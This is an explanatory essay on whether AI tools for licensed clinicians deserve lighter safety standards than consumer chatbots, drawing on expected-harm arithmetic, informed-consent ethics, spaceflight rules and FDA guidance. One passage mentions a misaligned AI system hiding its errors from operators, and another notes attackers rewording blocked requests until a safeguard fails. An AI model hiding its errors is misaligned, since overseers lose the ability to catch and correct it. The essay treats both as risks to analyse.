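# Should AI Systems for Trained Users Meet Different Safety Standards from Those for the Public?

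## Who operates an AI system and who bears its risk

Safety rules often depend on who will use a product. In medicine and aviation, regulators commonly set looser requirements for products that only trained people handle than for products that reach the public. An expert-user exemption is a rule that removes or relaxes a requirement because the users are trained. Whether AI systems should get such exemptions is now a practical question, because companies offer much the same AI to professionals and the public, and US rules on medical decision software already depend partly on whether the user is a doctor or a patient.

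The American company OpenAI offers a version of its chatbot, ChatGPT, for health professionals. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to write answers to questions. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, this version is free to US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists whose licence an outside company can verify. These users remain responsible for all care decisions and should check the answers independently where appropriate.

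Everyone else uses the ordinary version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people ask it health questions each week. Nobody checks whether these users are licensed. OpenAI warns them that ChatGPT can make mistakes and encourages them to discuss medical decisions with a professional.

AI systems for professionals and for the public run on similar models, and often the same ones. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes the professional version as free access to OpenAI's most capable current models, and paying members of the public also get very capable models. In OpenAI's own tests, however, GPT-5.4 did better on clinicians' tasks inside the professional version than on its own.

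Suppose a doctor and a parent at home both ask an AI model for the dose of ibuprofen for a child with a broken arm, and the model gives a dose ten times too high. The doctor will probably notice the error, but the parent may not. Should the model have to pass the same tests before either can use it?

### Operators, participants and bystanders

The operator is the person who uses or supervises an AI system and could correct it. A risk bearer is anyone the system may harm, whether or not they use it. In the ibuprofen case, the operator is the doctor in one instance and the parent in the other. The child is the main risk bearer in both because the child takes the dose, though the doctor's training may well protect the child.

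Risk bearers also differ in whether they have agreed to the risk. A participant knows of the risk and has chosen to take it. A bystander neither uses the system nor has agreed to be exposed to the risk. By these definitions, a patient whose doctor consults a chatbot without mentioning it is a bystander, even though the patient is in the consulting room, because being there doesn't amount to agreeing to the risk.

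Aviation regulators draw a similar, strict line for drones. EASA's *Who is an ‘uninvolved person’?*, guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, counts a person as involved in a drone flight only if they give explicit consent, understand the risk, receive instructions for an emergency and can keep track of the drone's position. UK CAA's *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions*, the equivalent guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, focuses primarily on protecting people outside the operation.

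Some people are neither bystanders nor participants. A man who types his symptoms into a chatbot without knowing it can be wrong isn't a bystander, because he is using the system, but he isn't a participant either, because he doesn't know the risk.

| Case | Who operates | Who is exposed | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby pilot's aircraft | The pilot | The pilot, any passengers and, slightly, people below | The pilot, and passengers who know the risk |
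| Doctor's diagnostic aid | The doctor | The patient | The patient, if the doctor explains the tool and the patient accepts it |
| Chatbot used for self-diagnosis | The person at home | The same person | That person, if they understand that the answers may be wrong |
| Model that finds software flaws | A security specialist | Everyone who relies on the software | Almost none of them |

On many non-commercial flights, the operators are the only people exposed to risk, apart from a very limited risk to third parties, according to EASA's discussion paper *European General Aviation Safety Strategy* (2012). A hobby pilot on such a flight is therefore the operator, participant and risk bearer. When a trained doctor uses the diagnostic aid, the patient bears the risk.

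People who use an AI system to diagnose themselves both operate it and bear its risk, but they lack a clinician's training. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which announced an early version of the consumer service, disclaimed this use, calling the service "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Yet OpenAI also works on getting its models to recognise when a user needs urgent care, which suggests that people do bring their symptoms to them.

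An AI model that finds software flaws is the case least like that of a pilot, who shares the risk with the passengers. A specialist can use the model to repair a hospital's computers or to break into them, and the patients whose records are on those computers have no say in which it does. Some developers restrict their strongest models of this kind to vetted users.

### What "expert" can mean

An exemption for experts takes several things for granted about them, and they don't always come together.

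A trained user's most obvious advantage is skill at spotting errors, as when a pharmacist sees that a dose is ten times too high. Understanding the risk is separate from that skill. A patient with a long illness may know that chatbots make things up and still be unable to tell which sentence is made up. A person also needs the power to stop the system. A radiologist who first opens an AI's report after the patient has gone home has the skill to spot an error but no chance to use it. None of this makes a user trustworthy, since a criminal hacker may spot every error, understand every risk and have full control of the system.

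OpenAI's licence check is good evidence that a clinician is trained, and perhaps some evidence that they are trustworthy, because they could lose their licence. It can't show whether they have ten minutes or thirty seconds to read an answer.

The product's design can fill some of the gaps the licence leaves. The clinicians' version gives citations, so a doctor can look up the source of a doubtful claim. In *HLTH26*, a trade-press report, Pennic (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of agents, which are AI systems that operate other software by clicking and typing. In one simulated task, the model GPT-6 Astra read a child's fracture notes and weight records, drafted ibuprofen instructions for the caregiver, and left them unsent for a clinician to approve. This step allows the clinician to stop a bad dose, but a clinician who approves forty such drafts in a morning might never use that power.

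### A simple model of expected harm

How much a trained operator is worth depends on the rest of the situation, and a short formula makes the dependence explicit:

Expected harm = number of uses × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × harm per uncaught error

Suppose doctors ask a model a million questions. The error rate is the share of answers with a mistake that could hurt someone. At 0.4%, there are 4,000 such answers. The catch rate is the share of those mistakes that the operator notices and corrects before they cause harm. If doctors catch 90%, 400 go uncorrected. If each of these causes a patient two extra days of illness on average, the expected harm is 800 extra days of illness.

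Now suppose that people at home ask the same million questions and catch 20% of the mistakes. Then 3,200 mistakes get through and cause 6,400 days of harm, eight times as much as with the doctors. To bring the harm down to the doctors' level, the developer would have to cut the error rate to an eighth, or 0.05%. The arithmetic case for an expert-user exemption is that a high catch rate can make up for a high error rate.

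Both catch rates are invented, but the error rate has some basis. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that in OpenAI's testing before the launch, clinicians tried out 6,924 conversations and physicians rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that when the model worked from patient records, physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe across 4,363 ratings. For the agents, the figure was 99% of 325 tasks, according to Pennic.

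These are good results, but they come from clinical work. The same model may do worse for a parent at home, who may leave out the child's weight. Reviewers may also have missed some mistakes, so the true error rate is probably somewhat higher than the measured one.

Relying on a high catch rate is risky. If doctors catch 80% of mistakes instead of 90%, the harm doubles. The average harm per mistake can also be misleading. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 mistakes cost twenty days each and the rest are harmless, so the average is still two days. If doctors catch all the harmless mistakes and miss the 400 serious ones, their catch rate is still 90%, but the harm is 8,000 days. "Harm per uncaught error" therefore has to mean the average over the mistakes that get through, because the average over all mistakes can be far too low.

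An uncaught error may also do more harm when the user is a professional. A doctor can prescribe strong drugs or order surgery based on a wrong answer, which a person at home mostly can't do. If an error missed by a doctor did eight times as much harm as one missed by a person at home, the doctors' advantage in the example would be gone.

The number of uses, by contrast, favours stricter standards for systems used by the public. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports billions of health messages a week. At one billion, an error rate of 0.4% would mean four million faulty answers every week. Error rates can fall quickly, though. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that the share of health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it does not give the starting rate. A 71% cut in the error rate would reduce the 6,400 days in the example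 to about 1,860, still more than twice the doctors' figure.

### Accidents and misuse

The formula covers accidents, including those involving a doctor who is tired, careless or too trusting and therefore has a low catch rate. It doesn't cover people who intend to cause harm.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on the dangers of very capable future AI, distinguishes misuse from mistakes. In misuse, the user is an adversary who instructs the system to cause harm. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realizing it. Because a mistake involves no adversary, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can cut the risk drastically.

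When the user is an attacker, the dangerous output is a correct one, such as a working method for breaking into a bank, so a lower error rate in the formula increases the risk. A higher catch rate also increases it, because an expert attacker notices the model's mistakes, fixes them, and ends up with a better attack. The skill that justifies a lighter standard for a doctor is therefore a reason for worry in an attacker.

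Attackers also choose their requests deliberately. Developers can add safeguards, which are measures around a model that limit harmful use, such as a program that blocks dangerous requests. Stopping 99% of dangerous requests is not equivalent to the 99% for clinical safety, because an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

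The DeepMind paper has a separate category, misalignment, for an AI system that takes actions it knows its developer did not intend. The formula also handles misalignment badly, because such a system might hide its errors from the operator, leaving no stable catch rate to measure. This is a serious limit, because the formula works best for mistakes, and the paper expects severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment.

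### Three answers

One view is that AI systems for trained users should meet a lighter standard, mainly because those users have more control over the risk. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, argues that people who fly privately are generally motivated and well placed to manage their own risk, and should have more discretion than an airline. By the same argument, a doctor who can recognise and discard a bad answer from an AI system needs the developer to provide less protection, and a stricter test would delay a useful tool for little gain in safety.

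Another answer is to hold AI systems to the same standard whoever uses them. A product's error rate stays the same from one user to the next, and a developer can measure it before release but can only estimate how many errors users will catch, because that depends on who they are and how busy they are. On this view, the safe course is to make the product good enough that it doesn't rely on users to catch its errors. Testing a product for both trained users and the public is at least feasible, since the more than 700,000 example responses that physicians have reviewed for OpenAI reflect use by both patients and clinicians.

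The remaining answer is to set the standard by the least protected person exposed, whoever operates the system, mainly because a product can be safe for the average person and dangerous for some. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models of the time for advice on health and money. Professionals from those fields had written profiles of imaginary clients, some comfortable, others with several troubles at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another language model then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular client. Answers that scored 5, "safe", for the generic user scored 3, "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable clients. The gap did not close even when the question included up to five facts about the client.

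The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because a model assigned them and the researchers did not check its ratings against a large set of human ratings. The direction of the results was the same for all three models and in both fields.

A rule that sets the standard by the least protected person at risk permits a light standard for a pilot flying alone over empty country, because the only person exposed is the pilot, who chose to be there. A single standard for all would not allow this. For a doctor's diagnostic aid, the least protected person is the patient, so the rule can be as strict as it would be for a chatbot used at home. How much stricter it is than the lighter standard depends on whether the doctor's check counts as protection, which depends on how many mistakes doctors catch.

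## What informed consent can and cannot justify

Regulators have one reason to accept a less reliable tool if a doctor catches its mistakes, and another if the people it might hurt have agreed to the risk. Informed consent is voluntary agreement to a risk by someone who knows about it and understands it, and it makes the person bearing the risk a participant.

The argument for giving informed consent weight starts with risks adults already choose, such as climbing mountains, taking dangerous jobs and refusing treatment. If they know what they are choosing, a rule that stops them overrides a decision that was theirs to make and denies them whatever they wanted from the activity. So a regulator may leave more risk in place for people who chose it than for people who didn't.

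The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that requiring consent in medicine lets a single non-expert patient veto some treatments, even against the will of many expert physicians. In the US, a doctor who treats a patient without consent may be liable for negligence or even battery.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek offers an explanation of why agreement matters so much. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), he argues that imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options they would otherwise have had. Someone who hides a trap on one of two paths through a wood has taken a safe path from every walker, including those who go the other way. A walker who knows about the trap and has another way home, but takes the trapped path for the thrill, has much less to complain about.

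Consent doesn't change any term in the formula for expected harm, though. If a million people at home all agree to the risk of faulty answers, they still suffer the same 6,400 days of illness. Those who agreed can no longer fairly complain, but people who didn't agree still can, such as the child with the broken arm. A parent can accept a risk for the child, but that is weaker permission than accepting it for oneself.

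### Starr's factor of a thousand

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr concluded that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

Starr relied on national accident records instead of asking people what they would accept. He assumed that the records reveal the risks society has come to tolerate, and that these preferences last long enough to guide later decisions. For each activity, he estimated the risk of death and the benefit in dollars, then plotted one against the other. The factor of a thousand is the approximate gap between the curve for voluntary activities and the lower curve for involuntary ones.

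Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked the calculation from Starr's data. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Driving and flying are odd entries, since most people who do either have some choice about it. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr placed that point arbitrarily along the benefit axis.

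When Otway and Cohen left out natural hazards and fitted lines to the remaining data, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Each doubling of the benefit therefore shrinks the gap between the two risk levels roughly twentyfold until the lines cross, so no single ratio describes it. The benefit figures were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another reasonable method. They called any numerical ratio based on these data speculative, but they thought personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter a good deal to what people accept.

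Even a well-measured gap would be hard to interpret. In surveys that psychologists ran in the 1970s, people rated the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, but also as unknown, uncontrollable, delayed and dreadful. If those qualities tend to occur together, some of the gap may be due to dread or lack of control rather than consent.

The risks people have put up with also don't establish which risks others may impose on them. A family beside a busy road tolerates the traffic, but that doesn't show that they agreed to it. Starr was probably right that people accept greater risks when they choose them, but a regulator can't use his number to justify letting an AI tool be a thousand times more dangerous because its users clicked "accept".

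### Can users of AI give valid consent?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists generally consider consent valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, is informed, and agrees voluntarily. Customers are informed about a product's risks only if the company discloses them and the customers understand them. They agree voluntarily only if they are free from threats and have a tolerable way to refuse.

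Disclosure is feasible for a tool with a narrow job. OpenAI published the share of clinical answers that physicians rated safe and accurate, and a doctor can weigh a figure like 99.6%. Disclosure is harder for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their safety claims. Labs could fix this by publishing more about both.

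However, a developer that can't quantify a risk has no honest number to give users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among the unsolved problems how to set limits on acceptable risk that are meaningfully tied to harms, and how to make deployment decisions when many impacts are hard to quantify.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, doubts that anyone can consent to a risk that nobody can estimate, because the information a rational person would need may not exist. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, consider the natural objection that patients consent to medicines even though these also have unexpected effects.

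Informed consent can justify risks that fall only on the person who consents. A volunteer in an early drug trial doesn't know the odds but does know that the worst case is roughly death, and an adult can accept that. Consent is a poor justification for using a model that finds software flaws, because nobody knows how bad the worst case is or who would be harmed. The user can't consent on behalf of other people.

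Consumer AI does worst on comprehension. People rarely read terms of service. In an experiment Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), students signed up for an invented social network whose terms included handing over their first-born child as payment, and nearly all missed the clause. A short warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is more likely to be read, but a parent who reads it still won't know whether to expect a clumsy sentence or a tenfold overdose.

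An average risk figure can also mislead the people in most danger. If answers are less safe for vulnerable people, as Kempermann and colleagues found, someone with debts and a chronic illness who fully understands the average figure will still underestimate their own risk.

Trained users are better able to understand the risks they consent to. A pharmacist knows what a tenfold overdose does to a child, and so learns far more from a brief warning than a parent would. Comprehension is the part of consent that best supports an exemption for expert users, at least when the expert is also the person harmed.

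How freely a person can refuse to use a chatbot depends on what else is available. Someone who can't afford a doctor can choose not to ask a chatbot about chest pain, but the alternative may be no advice at all. Taking the chatbot away could leave that person worse off, so a lack of alternatives is a poor reason to ban it. But the lack of alternatives does weaken the claim that the person chose to accept the chatbot's error rate, and so weakens the case for making the chatbot less safe than it could be.

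### Commercial spaceflight

Private spaceflight in the US relies on consent about as much as any industry does. In the 2004 law that set up the system, Congress compared space tourism to adventure travel and its customers to daredevils, according to SpaceNews. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches, but it mostly can't set rules to protect the people on board.

What those people must receive in writing depends on their role. Under *Informing crew of risk* (2026), in the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator must tell the crew that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. Passengers get the same statement and a good deal more. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires operators to disclose:

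- every known hazard that could cause death, serious injury or disability
- the fact that there are also hazards nobody knows about
- how many people have flown in space, and how many of them have died or suffered serious injury
- the record of the operator's own vehicle, including its accidents and whether the operator took corrective action

All of this has to make sense to someone with no specialised training. Passengers must have a chance to ask questions aloud. They must then sign and date a consent form that names the vehicle and states that they understand the risk and are there voluntarily.

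The crew are owed the least information, although they have the most to do with the vehicle. This makes more sense if their training already teaches them the hazards, and the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* does require crew to receive training and meet medical or other standards.

Some of the detail is better than anything in a typical app's terms of service. The FAA's draft guidance, *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, explains that passengers must be at least 18 to consent, and that an operator must get their consent before taking payment for the seat. Operators can take a deposit earlier only if it is refundable, so a passenger who reads the list of hazards and changes their mind gets the money back.

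The limit on safety rules for people on board, known as the learning period, lasts until January 1, 2028. Until then, under the U.S. Code, the government may restrict only designs and practices that have already killed or seriously injured someone on a licensed or permitted flight, or that contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of doing so. The government must also describe the incident that justifies the rule.

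The law does not reduce the FAA's power to protect the public, and the agency uses that power to regulate crew because other people depend on the pilots' competence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), the FAA treats the crew as part of the flight safety system, so it can set rules on their qualifications, medical screening and life support.

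An accident doesn't oblige the FAA to issue new rules. In 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed on a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The crash met the conditions for new rules, but the FAA issued none, and the accident investigators didn't recommend any.

Congress meant the learning period to end in 2012 but has extended it several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) reports that the FAA declared itself and the industry ready for a new safety framework in 2023. The RAND Corporation, which the FAA had hired to assess the question, concluded that Congress should let the period expire. A committee drawn largely from industry disagreed in 2025 and saw no urgent need for change. Critics argue that companies have little reason to finish their voluntary standards while Congress keeps extending the period.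 A consent-only period for a new AI product would probably face the same pressure for extensions.

The safety record given to passengers is accurate, but it covers too few flights for them to learn much about their risk. The Congressional Research Service counted one catastrophic failure in 36 commercial suborbital flights with people on board, a rate of 2.78%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to almost 15%. NASA doesn't rely on consent for its own astronauts. It requires companies that carry them to show that the estimated risk of losing the crew is no higher than 1 in 270.

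Operators can also describe hazards vaguely. If a rocket engine's turbo pump is dangerous, the FAA draft guidance lets the operator say only that the propulsion system has a hazard and that the risk is catastrophic. The law firm Procido LLP, in *FAA's Informed Consent Rules Leave Space Tourists Flying Blind* (2025), calls the result an "information lottery", in which one company may explain radiation risks thoroughly and another barely mention them. It blames the lack of a materiality standard, a test of which risks would affect a reasonable person's decision. Procido also objects that the rules focus on launch and re-entry, so a cancer that appears three years later doesn't count as a spaceflight injury.

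Passengers can ask for more information, which weakens the criticism a little, but an operator need only answer questions about an accident at the same general level. Passengers also sign waivers giving up legal claims, so the operator, which knows the most about the danger, may not have to pay for any harm.

### People nobody can ask

Consent covers the people on board the spacecraft. People under its flight path have not consented, and the FAA protects them with separate limits on risk. There are good reasons not to extend consent to them.

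Sven Ove Hansson's *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) argues that consent suits medicine because doctors deal with patients one at a time, but that it fails for groups. An engineer often can't identify everyone a project will affect. Even if the engineer could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, so one refusal could stop a project that would help millions. Hansson's more basic objection is that consent only lets people accept or refuse a plan someone else has already made, when they might want to help make it.

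Van de Poel reaches a similar conclusion by treating new technology as a social experiment. On this view, a technology is experimental if people have too little experience with it to readily assess its benefits and risks. A new kind of AI model is probably experimental, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Two earlier writers on engineering ethics, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, had proposed that a representative group could consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel asks whether the group would have to be unanimous. If so, a single member could again veto the technology. If a majority is enough, it's doubtful that the result is still consent.

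Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions in place of individual consent. People should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Because a majority might vote to sacrifice a few people for everyone else, other conditions protect vulnerable groups and require a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, with compensation for irreversible harm. Others require monitoring and a gradual increase in scale. A company that releases a model on its own judgement can monitor it and expand access slowly, but it can't give itself democratic approval.

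Hansson's own answer, in other work, is that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, and that this right gives way only when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but nearly all of them gain from having roads. A hospital patient might likewise accept AI that finds software flaws, if it mostly helps defenders and the patient shares in the benefit. This is an argument about fairness, so somebody has to show that the benefit is real, and the expertise of the person running the model doesn't show that.

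### Employees who can't easily refuse

Consent may be a weaker reason for an expert-user exemption when the users depend on the work for their income. Suppose a warehouse brings in robots that an AI system steers among the staff. The workers are well trained and know how the robots fail and where the stop button is. Like the hobby pilot, they both operate the system and bear its risks. But the pilot can stay at home on a windy day without losing income, while workers who refuse to work near the robots could lose theirs.

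Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, apply van de Poel's conditions to jobs like these. They point out that unequal power at work can lead employees to do things they would rather not do and that aren't in their contracts. Wearing a tracking device, for example, can feel compulsory to someone who doesn't want to stand out, even if the employer calls it voluntary. The paper is an ethical argument and doesn't measure how often this happens, but most employees will find it plausible.

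Spruit and colleagues argue that whether valid consent is possible depends on the relationship between the parties, including dependency, personal closeness and shared interests. More training does not reduce dependency, and may increase it if the skills are useful to only one employer.

It also matters when people are asked to consent. Space companies must give crew the notice about certification before hiring them, when they can still easily turn the job down. For crew already employed when the law passed in 2004, the U.S. Code required only that notice be given as early as possible, and in any case before launch. Most workers who encounter AI on the job today are in a position like that of the existing crew, because they were hired before the system arrived.

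Hosseini and colleagues want employers to inform workers of the risks, give them a say in how the technology is introduced, and let them withdraw. Withdrawal is the hardest of these to provide. A worker who can switch to another task without losing pay or prospects has something close to a free choice. If switching isn't possible on those terms, the employer can still rely on the worker's skill to prevent accidents, but it shouldn't treat signed consent as a reason to accept more accidents.

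### Patients and their doctors' AI

A doctor's understanding of a diagnostic aid doesn't replace the patient's agreement, and the patient has to be told about the tool before agreeing to it. Several US states now require some disclosure. In Texas, Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. Since January 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has imposed a broader duty on providers to disclose any use of AI in a patient's care no later than the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

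California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. This exempts expert users from disclosure, on the assumption that their review is good enough that the patient doesn't need to know AI wrote the message.

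These laws require disclosure, which is one condition of consent, but they don't ensure that the others are met. None of them requires the doctor to get the patient's agreement before using AI. A Texas patient who learns about the AI on the morning of an appointment can object or leave, but neither Texas law entitles that patient to the same care without AI.

Illinois goes further for therapy. Under a 2025 law, a therapist who wants to use AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's consent. The client can revoke that consent, and accepting a general terms-of-use agreement doesn't count as giving it.

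Not every use of medical AI seems to need consent like that. Doctors don't ask permission to use a particular reference book or laboratory machine, and a patient who has to sign ten AI forms will read them about as carelessly as the students read the terms of the invented social network. The materiality test that Procido wants for spaceflight would help identify which uses need consent. Few patients would change their minds because software drafted an appointment reminder, but many would want to know, and perhaps to refuse, if software read their scan and no radiologist looked at it.

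A patient's agreement still wouldn't settle how good the software has to be. Van de Poel notes that under the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, physicians remain responsible for their patients' health even after the patients give informed consent. So a doctor who has reason to distrust a tool can't make it acceptable by getting the patient's consent.

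## Software for doctors and software for patients

US medical device law contains the clearest expert-user exemption for AI now in force. The exemption depends on the doctor's ability to check the software's recommendations, regardless of whether the patient consents.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and many devices need FDA clearance or approval before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. One is software that gives health professionals recommendations about patients (section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act). If a product qualifies, its maker doesn't have to show the FDA that it works.

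### Four criteria

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, interprets the four criteria in the law. Software must meet all of them:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
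3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The ban on images and signals depends on the type of data, not the user's skill. Software may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan, and a single laboratory blood glucose result but not a continuous monitor's stream of readings. A program that reads CT scans is therefore a device even if its only users are experienced radiologists, who could look at the scans themselves.

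Well-understood and accepted sources have to support the relevance of the medical information the software uses. A heart-risk calculator can use blood pressure and smoking history, but if it also uses genetic variants that nobody has shown to matter for the recommendation, the FDA treats it as a device. This requirement makes sense if the doctor is the safeguard, because a doctor can't judge how much weight to give information whose relevance is unknown.

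Recommendations can be a list of options, ranked or unranked, but the software may not replace or direct the professional's judgement. "Professional" here covers anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, including pharmacists, social workers and respiratory therapists. FDAnews reported a lawyer's suggestion that the FDA might distinguish between professionals, since some would rely on the software more heavily than others. Under the current guidance, the FDA does this only indirectly, by expecting makers to write their explanations for the professionals who will use the product.

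The most demanding criterion is independent review. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, on which patients, and with what results. The software should also point out relevant facts and any missing data for each patient. In one of the agency's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure qualifies because it names the guideline it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and flags missing information.

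In another example, a program suggests what to do after a patient's annual mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the doctors who use it have enough time and training to assess the studies behind it. The program is still a device, because the doctors can't tell which facts it took from the patient's record, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables led to the recommendation.

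FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software* pointed out that the statute left unclear what standard would decide whether a professional can "independently review" a recommendation. The statute does let the government bring an exempt function back under device rules, after notice and a comment period, if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

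### One allergy tool, two users

The FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that helps a professional choose an over-the-counter allergy drug. It uses facts about the patient to work out which class of drug is likely to help most with seasonal allergies, then lists the drugs in that class. Suppose the maker also sells the tool as a phone app for people with hay fever.

| Criterion | Doctor's version | Patient's version |
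|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met: it uses symptoms and history | Met: it uses the same facts |
| Medical information | Met | Met |
| Recommendations to a professional | Met: the doctor considers the list | Not met: the list goes to the patient |
| Independent review by a professional | Met, if the doctor can see and check the basis | Not met: no professional is there to review it |
| Result | Not a device | A device |

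The doctor's and patient's versions have the same code and could make the same mistakes. The patient's version is a device because of who reads its answers, however well it explains them. The FDA holds that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

The result looks odd for hay fever, since the same patient can choose one of these drugs at a pharmacy without any help. But classifying an app as a device doesn't ban it. The FDA has separate policies that leave many low-risk products alone, and one of them might well cover an allergy app. The distinction matters more for another of the agency's examples, an app that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose. A wrong dose could be dangerous within hours, and the patient may have no one to check it.

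The FDA once considered treating software for doctors and software for patients more alike. An earlier draft, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software Guidance*, covered both. According to the law firm Covington, the drafts proposed not enforcing device rules for some consumer tools, but the FDA left that proposal out of its final guidance in 2022 and didn't restore it in 2026.

MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. Whether software counts as a medical device depends on the use its maker intends, so OpenAI's statement that its consumer health service isn't for diagnosis or treatment probably has legal value as well as warning users. An app marketed for choosing allergy drugs is a device, but a general chatbot that helps with the same choice, and also answers questions about chest pain, may not be. The rule for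 patient software is strict as written, but it doesn't cover the products that most patients use. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the current guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The four criteria are in the statute, so the FDA could change only how it interprets and enforces them.

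The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 guidance treated software as a medical device if it gave a doctor one answer instead of a list. Covington notes that developers seemed to have to offer a list of options even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements in such cases, provided the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program can recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

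Lawyers differ on the legal status of these programs. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's summary, states that software with a single recommendation can now count as a non-device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) concludes that such software still fails the third criterion and that the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. The FDA's own text supports the second reading, as does *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March briefing at which an FDA official said that such software fails the criterion. Developers can sell the antibiotic program either way, but the FDA could decide to regulate it without any change in the law.

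Risk scores get similar treatment. In 2022 the FDA regarded a score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which made the software a device. It now lists several risk calculators that it will not regulate as devices, including one that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

If the same calculator predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, the FDA still regulates it, because the doctor may not have time to check the reasoning before acting. The agency has moved this limit on urgent decisions from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review. Alarms for sepsis or stroke remain devices. At the March briefing, the official added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours may still be exempt, and that use in acute care doesn't decide this by itself. Covington complains that the FDA still hasn't explained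 when a decision counts as time-critical.

The FDA worries about urgent decisions because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A doctor may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The guidance now also discusses automation bias under independent review. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA's only cited source is a 2004 aeronautics paper, which predates widespread smartphone use. One old paper is weak support, but its age doesn't show that the effect has gone away. Trials of doctors using AI are better evidence of whether it has.

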